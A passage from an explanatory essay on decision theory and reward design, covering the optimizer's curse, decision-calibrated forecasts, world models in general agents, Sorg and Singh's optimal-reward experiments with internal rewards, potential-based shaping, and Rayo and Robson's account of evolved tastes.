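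An agent who takes the option with the highest corrected estimate is no longer disappointed on average. Each corrected estimate is the average true value of an option given all the evidence she has. She learns nothing new by noticing which estimate is highest, because she already had the whole list. By contrast, in *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse*, an item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only his own estimate. Winning would show him that the others estimated less, so he has to lower his bid further than the formula suggests.

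The correction depends on how accurate the prior is. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that some optimism remains if the agent assumes that true values are more spread out than they are. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and she assumes a prior variance of 3 when it is actually 1. She then multiplies her estimates by 3/4 instead of 1/2, so she corrects an estimate of 2.0 to 1.5 instead of 1.0. One remedy is to treat the spread as unknown too and learn it from the estimates.

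### When the correction changes a choice

Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, as before, and the raw estimates of two flats are 2.0 and 1.6. If both estimates have a noise variance of 1, correcting for the noise shrinks them to 1.0 and 0.8. The agent takes the first flat whether or not she makes this correction. Without it, she expects 2.0 and gets 1.0 on average, so she is badly calibrated but ends up no worse off.

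Now suppose she saw the first flat only in photographs, so that its estimate has a noise variance of 3. That estimate now shrinks to 0.5, while the second still shrinks to 0.8, so she should take the second flat. If she goes by the raw estimates, she takes the first and loses 0.3 on average.

In the last version, she has seen the first flat properly, so the noise variance is 1 again, but there is no second flat. She has to decide whether to move, and she knows that moving itself means a loss of 1.2 on the same scale. With the raw estimate, the net gain is 0.8, so without the correction she moves. The corrected estimate is 1.0, so she should expect a net loss of 0.2 if she moves.

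| Choice | Raw values | Corrected values | Without correction | With correction | Average loss from not correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flats, equal noise | 2.0 and 1.6 | 1.0 and 0.8 | first flat | first flat | 0 |
| Two flats, first one noisier | 2.0 and 1.6 | 0.5 and 0.8 | first flat | second flat | 0.3 |
| First flat, with a known cost of 1.2 | 0.8 net | −0.2 net | moves | stays | 0.2 |

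If she repeatedly chooses between two random flats, one with a noise variance of 3 and the other with 1, and relies on the raw estimates, she expects about 0.98 each time but gets 0.33 on average. She expects about three times what she gets, but her choices are only about 6% worse than they could be, since the correction would raise her average to just 0.35. Raw estimates do more harm when she must weigh an offer against a known cost. If she gets a series of single offers, each with a noise variance of 1 and a cost of 1.2, she accepts about a fifth of them and loses 0.04 per offer on average, so she would do better to refuse them all. With the correction, she accepts fewer than one in twenty and gains about 0.01 per offer.

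Miscalibration matters only when it changes a choice. An agent who overestimates every option by the same factor still picks the best one. But even a uniform overestimate can do harm when she compares an option with something she knows exactly, such as a price or her current situation. These points concern random errors, but a systematically wrong goal raises a separate problem when an agent searches very hard for high values.

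An agent that can't correct its estimates may do better with a false goal. Suppose the flat-hunter's V counts every cost double. The first flat then looks like 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, and she stays put, as she should. If the noise variance is always 1, this V gives the right answer for any estimate x and cost c, because x/2 > c exactly when x > 2c. So it is adaptive as long as she has to rely on raw estimates, but only for that amount of noise. With a noise variance of 3, she would have to count costs four times over. If her estimates were exact, counting costs double would make her turn down good flats.

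Correcting estimates also takes effort, and the gain may not justify it. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues that an agent with limited time and memory does not always do best by approximating the ideal Bayesian answer, and cites cases in which a non-Bayesian rule of thumb does better with the same resources. In the series of choices between two flats, the correction gained her about 0.02 per choice. If the effort of working out how noisy each estimate is would outweigh that gain, she should take the flat with the higher raw estimate.

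### Forecasts that are right where it matters

If miscalibration matters only where it changes a choice, a forecaster could concentrate on correcting it there. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, using the example of a company that sells predictions to hospitals with different treatments and priorities. The predictions might be the probabilities of various skin diseases given a photograph. Full calibration would require that, among all patients given the same list of probabilities, the diseases occur in exactly those proportions. The data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of diseases.

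Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, decision calibration. It applies to a chosen set of loss functions, each of which specifies how bad every action is given every outcome. Each loss function has a best rule, which always takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the predictions. The predictions are decision-calibrated if, for every pairing of a loss function with one of these rules, the average loss computed from the predictions equals the actual average loss.

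Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 40%. On half of her umbrella days, the forecast is 60% but it rains 80% of the time. On the other half, the forecast is 80% but it rains 60% of the time. The forecasts average 70%, and it rains on 70% of those days. If the forecasts for the remaining days are also right on average, she can rely on them completely. Her neighbour can't, because he cancels his picnic when the forecast is above 70%. He stays at home on the days with a 60% chance of rain and goes out on the days with an 80% chance.

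With decision-calibrated predictions, the hospital knows in advance how much loss to expect on average, and it can't reduce that loss by using the best rule for a different loss function in the set. The predicted loss is correct for each of these rules, and the hospital's own rule has the lowest predicted loss, so it also has the lowest actual loss. A hospital whose true goal is U therefore gains nothing by acting on some other V from the set, as the flat-hunter did by counting costs double. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) extends this to predictions that are only approximately decision-calibrated. The most an agent could gain by adopting another agent's goal is proportional to the calibration error and to the number of actions.

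The requirement becomes practical when the number of actions is limited. The rule for choosing among K actions divides the possible predictions into K regions, one for each action, and the predictions need to be right only on average within each region. The amount of data required then grows polynomially with the number of actions and diseases. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for any one loss function, the original predictions can be replaced with at most K different ones that are fully calibrated and lead to the same choices. These replacements describe the patients in less detail but work equally well for that decision.

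They tested a recalibration method on a set of skin-lesion images in seven categories. In one example, where the choice was to treat or not, a hospital that trusted the original predictions would generally have suffered much more loss than it expected. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses nearly matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, the method narrowed the gap between expected and actual loss but improved the decisions only slightly. Users of the predictions would mainly gain a better idea of how well their choices will turn out, much as the flat-hunter does when her two estimates are equally noisy.

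A forecast can be decision-calibrated and still be uninformative. A company that gave every patient the average probabilities for the whole population would pass the test, like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The guarantee also holds only on average over patients, so the hospital can't promise a low expected loss to any one of them.

Later work measures how much an agent can lose by trusting miscalibrated forecasts. Swap regret is the most an agent could gain by changing its response to each forecast, for example by treating every forecast of 60% as if it were 80%. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that this equals the payoff gained from recalibrating the forecasts, and that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if swap regret is zero in every decision problem. Hu and Wu (2024) proposed measuring a forecaster's error by Calibration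 Decision Loss, the largest swap regret across all decision problems with bounded payoffs. As *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains, if this loss is low, anyone who faces such a problem will lose little by trusting the forecasts. A high value means only that someone could lose a lot in at least one such problem, which the people using the forecasts may never face.

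Forecasts may not need to be fully calibrated even to protect every possible user. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) describes a result by Roth and Shi (2024), who make forecasts unbiased only on a carefully chosen set of events. Every user's swap regret then shrinks towards zero, and faster than with calibrated forecasts.

### Can a more accurate model be worse?

*More accurate models can be worse*, an online essay, argues that improving an agent's model of the world can make the agent worse at achieving its goal. In its example, a hungry tourist has a map of the restaurants and sights, and a villain replaces it with a thick book that lists where every resident of the city lives. The book contains more information than the map and would do better on a general test of knowledge about the city, but it doesn't help the tourist find lunch.

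The essay's second story is meant to show that more accurate models can be worse even on average across many possible goals. The villain locks the tourist in a room with a deadly trap and offers to swap the book for a library about the trap. The tourist accepts, then learns that the password to the door was on page 152 of the book. The swap is bad for almost any goal, because nearly all goals require getting out alive.

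In both stories, one body of information replaces another. If the tourist had kept the map as well as the book, he could have ignored the book and done just as well as before. In general, extra information can't lower the expected score of an agent that gets it for free and uses it correctly, provided nobody reacts to the agent having it. So the stories show that an agent can do worse by giving up useful information for a larger amount of useless information, not that learning more is harmful. The essay acknowledges that this is a standard point about the value of information.

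The point still matters for building agents, because engineers sometimes train a model to predict the world and then train a separate part of the system to choose actions with it. A model with limited capacity has to trade one kind of knowledge for another, and a general measure of predictive accuracy doesn't indicate which kind the agent will need. One commenter objected that accuracy only means something relative to a set of questions, and that the right questions are those the agent will ask when deciding what to do. The author replied that in practice, developers measure accuracy on data samples chosen in advance.

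Another commenter gave a better example, because it involves adding information. When someone queries a database, a program called an optimizer estimates how long various ways to find the answer would take and picks the fastest. Giving it more detailed statistics usually helps but occasionally makes it pick a worse plan. This could happen, for example, if errors used to cancel out. Suppose two plans really take 10 and 12 seconds, and the program estimates 20 and 24. It picks the faster plan. If better statistics correct only the second estimate, the program compares 20 with 12 and picks the slower plan, although its estimates are more accurate overall. This doesn't contradict the general result, because the program has no information showing that the first estimate is still twice as high as it should be.

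### What an agent with many goals has to know

An agent with one simple goal can do without most facts about its environment, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent with many different goals can't. Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. The agent sees the current state completely and receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, or doing either of two such things. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

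Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If n is greater than 1, someone who knows how the agent would act on each goal can calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must also have a model this accurate if it can do so for goals about nine times as deep. But if an event is rare, with P = 0.01, the bound for the first agent is about 0.015, which is more than P itself, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

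Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and an agent will press it 100 times. Before any presses, the agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Satisfying either one counts as success. If r is 20, a good agent commits to "more than 20". As r rises, it eventually switches to "at most r", and an optimal agent switches at r = 70, the median number of openings. An observer who tries different values of r can find the switch and infer that the probability is close to 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

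This doesn't mean every competent agent needs a good model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve on the next step even if its choices reveal nothing about the value of P. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, just as the flat-hunter choosing between two equally noisy estimates needs only their order.

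The theorem's guarantee holds only for agents that are competent at every goal in a suitable set, and real agents may not be. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities from these agents with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

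*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that choose at random, although a random agent must have δ below one half. The limit is needed because, in the door example, an agent that tosses a coin to decide between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the door, whatever the true probability is.

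In all of these results, the agent receives its goals as inputs, and its score depends on whether it achieves them. The results therefore don't show how accurate an agent's model of its own goal must be. A tourist who knows a city well could still spend the week in museums because he is wrong about what he enjoys. The results also don't directly cover an agent with only one terminal goal, although such an agent may need an accurate model of the world if it has to pursue many instrumental goals.

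## Artificial foragers given a goal other than their designer's

The flat-hunter who counted every cost double did better with a false goal because she had no way to correct her estimates. Some reinforcement learning researchers deliberately give their agents false goals for similar reasons. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, pointed out that the reward function used to score an agent is usually also what the agent tries to maximise. They separated the two, so that U scores the agent and V, the internal reward, is what it tries to maximise. The optimal reward problem is to find the V that gives a particular agent the highest expected score on U in the environments it will face. If U is itself a candidate for V, the best candidate scores at least as well as U, but there may be no candidate that scores higher.

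One of their experiments puts an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point each time it eats and nothing for drinking, but it can't eat while thirsty. It uses Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much total reward will follow each action in each situation. The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best version of the designer's reward included a penalty for thirst, probably because drinking otherwise leads to reward only much later, when the agent reaches the food. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. Under some larger penalties, the agent spent less of its life thirsty but drank so often that it ate less.

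### Six kinds of agent

Singh and colleagues thought of evolution as the designer. Sorg and colleagues applied the idea to human designers, and proposed that giving an agent a goal different from its designer's helps because the agent is limited. They compared six agents that differed in their reward and other settings, such as how far ahead they planned or how fast they learned.

| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings the machine can run | Best of all possible settings |
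|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Each step to the right or down in this table gives the designer more to choose from, so by definition the score can't fall. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. Sorg and colleagues make the stronger claim that E often scores strictly higher than B. If so, a designer who has already found the best settings can still gain by changing the agent's goal.

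They only conjectured that unbounded agents gain nothing from a different goal. (The paper states this about E and F, but its reason, that an unbounded agent can maximise the designer's reward perfectly, fits C and F.) Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), asserts it outright. The claim follows from the earlier proof about faithful representations if "all possible settings" covers every way of choosing actions from past observations.

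Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D. This comparison is weaker evidence for the claim about B and E, since A may do badly because of settings that the designer could have improved without changing its goal. The food and water experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers also tried several learning and exploration rates for each reward and kept the best result.

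### Worms out of reach and out of sight

Most of the experiments by Sorg and colleagues take place in small grid worlds. In the first, each row of a 3 × 3 grid is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and one corridor has a worm at its dead end. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the dead end of one of the other two. U is the average number of worms eaten per step.

The agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, every action looks equally worthless and the agent picks one at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions the agent hadn't taken recently in the same situation. The bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. This value is 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. The bonus keeps the agent moving to places it hasn't visited lately,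 which soon brings the worm within range.

For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best combination of this bonus and a reward for eating. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so it acts randomly whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more it can always find a route to the worm, and no internal reward does better than the designer's. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. This fits the conjecture about unbounded agents, at least in one small world.

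In the second experiment, the agent can plan any number of steps ahead but sees the worm only when they are on the same square. It also treats what it currently sees as a full description of its situation, so it can't consider where it has already looked. The table gives the results in worms per step, along with those of two later experiments.

| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark Room | Windy room |
|---|---|---|---|
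| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Over the 200,000 steps of each hidden-worm trial, the agent with the designer's reward eats fewer than two worms on average. The random agent eats about 1,200, and the one with the best internal reward about 14,900. The reference agent, which remembers where it has looked and works out where the worm could be, eats about 23,000.

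The agent with the designer's reward does worse than chance because it keeps looking for food where it last found some. At first it has no reason to prefer any action, so it wanders at random. Suppose it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. It predicts food from how often it has found food in each position, so it now expects food there. But the next worm is always in another corridor. The agent goes back and finds nothing, and its estimate falls from one in one to one in two, then one in three, without ever reaching zero. It has never seen a worm in the other corridors, so it expects none there and keeps returning to the one corridor where the worm can't be. A random agent eventually finds the right one.

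In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran the same agents for lifetimes of 10,000 steps. With the designer's reward, the agent ate 1.09 worms on average, not much less than in lifetimes twenty times as long. This suggests that it usually ate one worm and then got stuck.

The agent with the best internal reward predicts food in the same faulty way. But its reward weights the bonus at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147, so the bonus outweighs the false expectation and the agent searches the corridors systematically. It still needs some reward for eating, or it would usually ignore a worm on its own square.

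The comparison with the designer's reward exaggerates what the bonus achieves. The agent given the designer's reward has no rule for exploring, and even acting at random would raise its score about 700-fold. The agent given the internal reward scores about 12 times as high as one acting at random, which is a better measure of how much systematic search helps. It still scores well below the reference agent, which keeps the designer's goal and has a better memory. Improving the agent's memory is therefore the better fix if the designer can do it.

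### Places the agent can't model

In the Dark Room experiment, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners of the grid, and a dark room covers two squares in the middle. The agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares. With the designer's reward, the agent never learns to cross the room. It repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side, expecting that it will sometimes come out on the other.

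The best internal reward makes the agent go round the room. It combines a reward for eating with a penalty for going where the agent's recent predictions have been wrong. Every move has a 10% chance of failing, but once the agent has correctly learned that chance, its errors average about zero, so the penalty mostly affects places where its model is wrong. A new agent has a bad model of everywhere and might avoid the whole world, so the reward also includes a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, which fades with experience.

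With this reward the agent scores 0.0895, compared with 0.0138 for the designer's reward and 0.0903 for the reference agent. Sorg and colleagues call the reference agent optimal, but in this experiment and the next it is only the best of the agents that avoid the hard-to-model squares. According to Sorg's thesis, a truly unbounded agent would probably go through the dark room. The small gap between this agent and the reference agent therefore shows that it avoids the room efficiently, but we don't know how much it loses by avoiding the room.

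The researchers then tested the same reward in the Windy room. A fan in the bottom-middle square blows away from the worm, and an agent standing there fails to move in its chosen direction 95% of the time. The agent's model assumes that movement doesn't depend on the worm's location, so the agent misjudges the wind and keeps trying to push through. The reward tuned for the Dark Room scored 0.0782 in the Windy room, close to the 0.0806 scored by the reward tuned for the Windy room itself. Rounding the weights to 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for unfamiliar actions gave scores of 0.0896 in the Dark Room and 0.0801 in the Windy room.

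The transfer result makes it less likely that the search only found numbers that suited one grid. Both rooms have a place that the agent models badly and a way around it. If the only route to the food went through the dark room, a strong penalty for model error could keep the agent hungry. Sorg and colleagues call the transfer result small and preliminary.

The researchers' last experiment used a standard test problem, the acrobot, which is a robot arm with two links that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply torque only at the elbow, and it has to swing the tip above a line in as few steps as possible. It uses Q-learning, with the arm's angles and speeds each coarsely divided into bins. The researchers measured the tip's height h on a scale from −1 to 1, with the line at 0.5, and found that a reward of about −0.1 + h per step worked best. This reward beat the designer's at every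 resolution except the coarsest, two bins, and improving the reward often helped more than using finer bins.

This reward is helpful but false. An agent that could hold the tip at a height of 0.4 would earn 0.3 on every step, so with no discount for delay it would prefer staying there to finishing. The reward helps the limited learner because the learner can use the tip's height to judge its progress long before it first crosses the line.

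### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Designers can add rewards without creating this kind of conflict. Adding rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong in the same way as the marathon runner's reward for improvement. Sorg describes an agent that received a small bonus for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles.

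Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that an added reward is safe if it is a difference of potentials. For a move from state s, with potential Φ(s), to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which means that a reward counts γ times as much for each step it is delayed. Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, the added rewards come to

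[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel. If the agent continues indefinitely, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term for the final state shrinks to zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does, so its ranking of ways to behave doesn't change. With γ = 1, the cyclist would gain nothing by riding in a circle.

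Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in general, although some can be safe in a particular environment. Lowering the reward for a move that is already bad, for example, doesn't change which move is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best behaviour in a given task.

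Shaping can speed up learning because an agent that hasn't yet found the best behaviour still reacts to the extra rewards. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on agents such as Q-learners as changing their initial estimates of how good each action is. Experience gradually overwrites those estimates, so the effect is temporary.

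Shaping couldn't help the agent in the hidden-worm experiment. That agent already plans perfectly under its faulty model, and shaping doesn't change which plan is best under that model, so the agent would still go back to the empty corridor. The bonus for actions not taken recently works because it changes the agent's long-term behaviour.

Shaping helps an agent whose only weakness is that it can't plan far enough ahead. Sorg proves that adding a shaping reward has the same effect as scoring the states at the end of the agent's search, as a chess program does when it stops looking ahead and counts material. If each state's potential equals the best total reward obtainable from there, an agent that looks ahead only a step or two will choose perfectly. But a designer who knew those totals would already have solved the problem. To use the recency bonus, the designer needs to know only that the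 agent will have to search.

Shaping also can't treat two routes differently if they begin and end in the same states and take the same number of steps, because the potentials in between cancel. Other internal rewards can, which matters if the agent's planning is unreliable along one of the routes, as it was in the dark room.

### A false goal or a way of exploring?

It may seem odd to say that an agent with a bonus for trying actions has a false goal, since we could also say that it wants worms and has a good method of looking for them. An agent with the designer's goal and a separate rule, such as "if you see no worm, take the action you have gone longest without trying", might behave in much the same way.

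The thesis offers some support for this view. An ideal agent with the designer's goal would explore whenever what it expected to learn was worth the time, but working this out usually takes too much computation. Sorg shows that a simpler agent can instead use a bonus for actions whose effects it is unsure about, and proves a limit on how many steps it will need to behave nearly optimally with high probability. However, the bonus directly rewards exploration, which is useful only as a means, and rewarding a means has its own dangers.

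But the recency bonus doesn't fade as the agent learns. With the weights from the hidden-worm experiment, an action the agent last took ten steps ago earns about 0.89, roughly six times the reward for eating a worm. With perfect sight and the same reward, the agent would still give up worms for variety whenever the two conflicted, so variety looks more like a goal than a method. The bonus is part of V because the agent's choices depend on it, and V is false because it can rank a varied walk with no food above a meal.

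Another of Sorg's experiments avoids the question, because the agent's internal reward depends only on what it has eaten. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1. To get a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it across a grid without eating it. Learning this takes about 12,000 steps, and Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have time to benefit from it. The best internal reward therefore rewarded worms highly and penalised fish heavily, the reverse of the designer's order. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it favoured fish and penalised eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait. With the designer's reward, the agent did not gain from fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had added the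 constant that worked best with that reward. Such a constant affects how readily a Q-learner tries new things. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an adaptive false goal, and it depends on how much time the agent has.

At the other extreme, a reward function can amount to a list of instructions. If a designer gives the agent 0 for the action she wants in each situation and −1 for anything else, the agent will do as instructed, however bad its model of the world. By contrast, a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise leaves the agent to find the way. Most of the internal rewards here are somewhere in between, specifying partly what to achieve and partly how. The more a reward specifies how to act, the less the agent's success shows about the benefits of misrepresenting a goal.

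### Someone has to know the true goal

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the internal reward by trying many candidates and scoring them on U. A false V helped because they used the true goal to select it. An agent that was wrong about its goal by chance would not have this advantage. The thirst penalty showed that even the right kind of error can be too large.

The method therefore doesn't help designers who are unsure what they want. Sorg sets this problem aside, but describes how it might arise with a self-driving car. A designer might penalise crashes and reward arrival, then find that the car drives on the hard shoulder because she didn't penalise that. If she searched for the internal reward that scored best on that incomplete goal, she might get a car that used the shoulder more effectively.

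The search also takes computation, which the scores leave out. Sorg acknowledges this and suggests asking whether the designer would do better to use that computation on the agent itself, for example on deeper planning. In the first foraging experiment, a good reward sometimes helped as much as two more steps of planning, but if an agent needs only a little more depth, improving it directly may take less computation.

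The designer can avoid running thousands of separate trials by letting the agent adjust its internal reward as it acts. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, describes a method for this called PGRD (policy gradient for reward design). At each step, the agent plans with its current internal reward, acts, and receives the designer's reward for the result. It then adjusts the weights in its internal reward in the direction it estimates will increase the designer's reward. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The designer still has to supply U as feedback.

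The agent now has both U and V. It plans with V and uses U to correct V. This is similar to a person who follows a rule of thumb and revises it when she sees how things turn out, although she may lack PGRD's direct access to the true score.

The method can make up for a very bad model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove that if the internal reward has a separate entry for each combination of observation and action, the designer can choose entries that produce any behaviour, whatever the agent's model predicts. The entries subtract in advance whatever the planner will add. In a test reported in the thesis, agents with a poor model learned more than ten times as slowly as agents with a good one but eventually reached the best possible score. Those that planned furthest ahead with the poor model took longest, and by then the reward was mostly correcting the planner's mistakes.

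Sorg also tried PGRD on Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions. The agent sampled 100 possible continuations before each move and chose the move that looked best. Sorg compared two kinds of learned objective. One was a reward that could depend on the route through the game, and the other was a score for the final position of each continuation, which is equivalent to shaping. The two did about equally well when the agent looked 2 moves ahead, and the route-dependent rewards did better at 16. At 32, the best route-dependent reward and the best final-position score were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suspects that 100 samples were too few for continuations that long, which left the estimates too biased for either method to correct.

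## Why animals want food and not only offspring

Sorg and his colleagues found good goals for their agents by trying many and keeping those that scored best. Natural selection works similarly on animals, with reproductive success as the score. Yet a hungry fox wants the rabbit, not the cubs the meal might help it raise. People also want food, warmth and company for their own sakes, and will often give up some chance of having children to get them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why selection didn't produce animals that want only offspring and treat food purely as a means to them.

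The fact that food helps animals reproduce doesn't by itself explain why they want food as well as offspring. An animal that wanted only offspring, and knew exactly what food did for it, would eat as much as was useful without needing to like it. Rayo and Robson's explanation is that the animal wouldn't know exactly what food did for it.

An animal couldn't easily learn from experience what leads to offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, note that only about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a successful birth, and that trial and error would be too slow to be useful for learning which nutrients lead to healthy births. Selection can't easily build in this knowledge, because a brain that understood vitamin A would require a very unlikely series of mutations. But a small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, and if the animals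 that like carrots leave more descendants, the taste spreads.

### An inherited fact and a local one

In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual's fitness, y, depends on its action x and on a state of the world σ that it can't see. Two facts give partial information about σ. The first, s, stays the same over evolutionary time. For example, fatty food is a vital source of energy. The second, t, is local, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. Rayo and Robson describe selection as a designer who sees s and chooses the individual's utility function. The individual then sees t and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The designer is a metaphor for the result of a long process of trial and error, which they don't model.

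They consider four cases, depending on whether the individual knows s and whether its utility function can vary with t.

| | Utility can vary with t | Utility can't vary with t |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows s | Wanting only offspring works, and so does a fixed response to each t | Wanting only offspring works |
| Individual doesn't know s | A fixed response to each t works | Wanting offspring plus a taste for the action works |

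People don't seem to know s. For example, a woman isn't born knowing that her children's health depends partly on whether her immune system is compatible with their father's, but compatible men seem to smell good to her. If utility could vary with every detail of t, selection could assign 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to all others. The individual would then be an automaton, like an agent whose reward function amounts to a list of instructions. People's tastes do vary somewhat with their circumstances (a cold drink is more pleasant on a hot day), but people also draw conclusions from evidence and change their plans, which an automaton wouldn't need to do. Rayo and Robson therefore concentrate on the case in which the individual doesn't know s and its utility doesn't vary with t.

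They prove that the individual will take the best action given both facts if its utility is y + α(x, s), where α is an added taste for the action itself. The proof assumes that extra effort brings diminishing returns, that a higher σ makes more effort worthwhile, and that higher values of s and t both indicate a higher σ. When there are several kinds of action, it also assumes that doing more of one does not make the others less worthwhile.

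To construct α, take any action x and find the local fact at which x would be the best action given s. Call it t(x, s). An individual that saw this local fact and wanted only offspring would usually prefer to do somewhat more or less than x, because it wouldn't know s. The slope of α at x cancels that preference:

α′(x) = −E[∂y/∂x | t(x, s)].

An individual that sees t therefore has no reason to move away from the best action. At any lower x, t(x, s) is below the t it saw, so the individual is more optimistic about σ than the slope allows for and wants to do more. At any higher x, it wants to do less.

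### A taste for foraging

Suppose x is how much harder than usual an animal forages, and its fitness is σx − x²/2, where σ is the return on foraging and x²/2 is the penalty for changing effort. The prior on σ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Two pieces of evidence, s and t, each equal σ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the animal estimates σ as t/2 if it knows only t, and as (s + t)/3 if it knows both. The best x equals the estimate of σ, so an animal that wants only offspring and knows only t chooses t/2.

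What taste would make it choose (s + t)/3? That action equals x when t = 3x − s. An animal that sees this t estimates σ as (3x − s)/2, so it thinks that a little more foraging is worth (3x − s)/2 − x, or (x − s)/2. The slope of α has to cancel this, so it is (s − x)/2, which gives α = sx/2 − x²/4. The animal's expected utility is then

tx/2 − x²/2 + sx/2 − x²/4 = (s + t)x/2 − 3x²/4,

which is highest at x = (s + t)/3.

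The table shows what happens if s = 2 and t = 1.

| What the animal values | Action x | Fitness it expects | Expected fitness given both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring only | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Offspring plus a taste for foraging | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The animal with the taste forages more, which by its own estimate lowers its fitness by 0.125 but, given both facts, raises it by 0.125. Averaged over all values of s and t, the taste raises fitness from 1/4 to 1/3. An animal that could see σ itself would average 1/2.

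This is consistent with the earlier argument that V = U is hard to beat, because there the agent's information was fixed. Here V depends on s, which the animal can't see, so an animal that acts on V uses information it would otherwise lack.

The animal doesn't need a concept of offspring. Rayo and Robson point out that its utility can be divided into parts in more than one way, because fitness itself depends on the action. In the example, its utility is (σ + s/2)x − 3x²/4, which could equally well describe an animal that likes food and dislikes effort. The dislike is 1.5 times the true cost, x²/2. Rayo and Robson also suggest that tasks requiring the same physical effort can feel easier or harder, so a 10 km walk may seem easier with a magnificent view than on the way to work.

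The strength of the taste depends on how precise the two facts are. In the example, α is half of (sx − x²/2). If the variance of the noise in s fell from 1 to 1/4, the multiplier would rise from 1/2 to 2. If the variance of the noise in t fell to 1/4 instead, the multiplier would drop to 1/5, because the animal could mostly rely on what it saw.

Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker crossing Baffin Island. She worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are the greater danger overall because she has to cross so many. A strong inherited fear of bears does little harm, because she would rarely have a good reason to approach one, whatever the local circumstances. But she often has good reason to cross a river, and she can judge the crossing better on the spot. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) say that how strongly an individual desires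 something depends on how ignorant the individual is of its significance. They reject the common view that we want things in proportion to how much they contribute to fitness.

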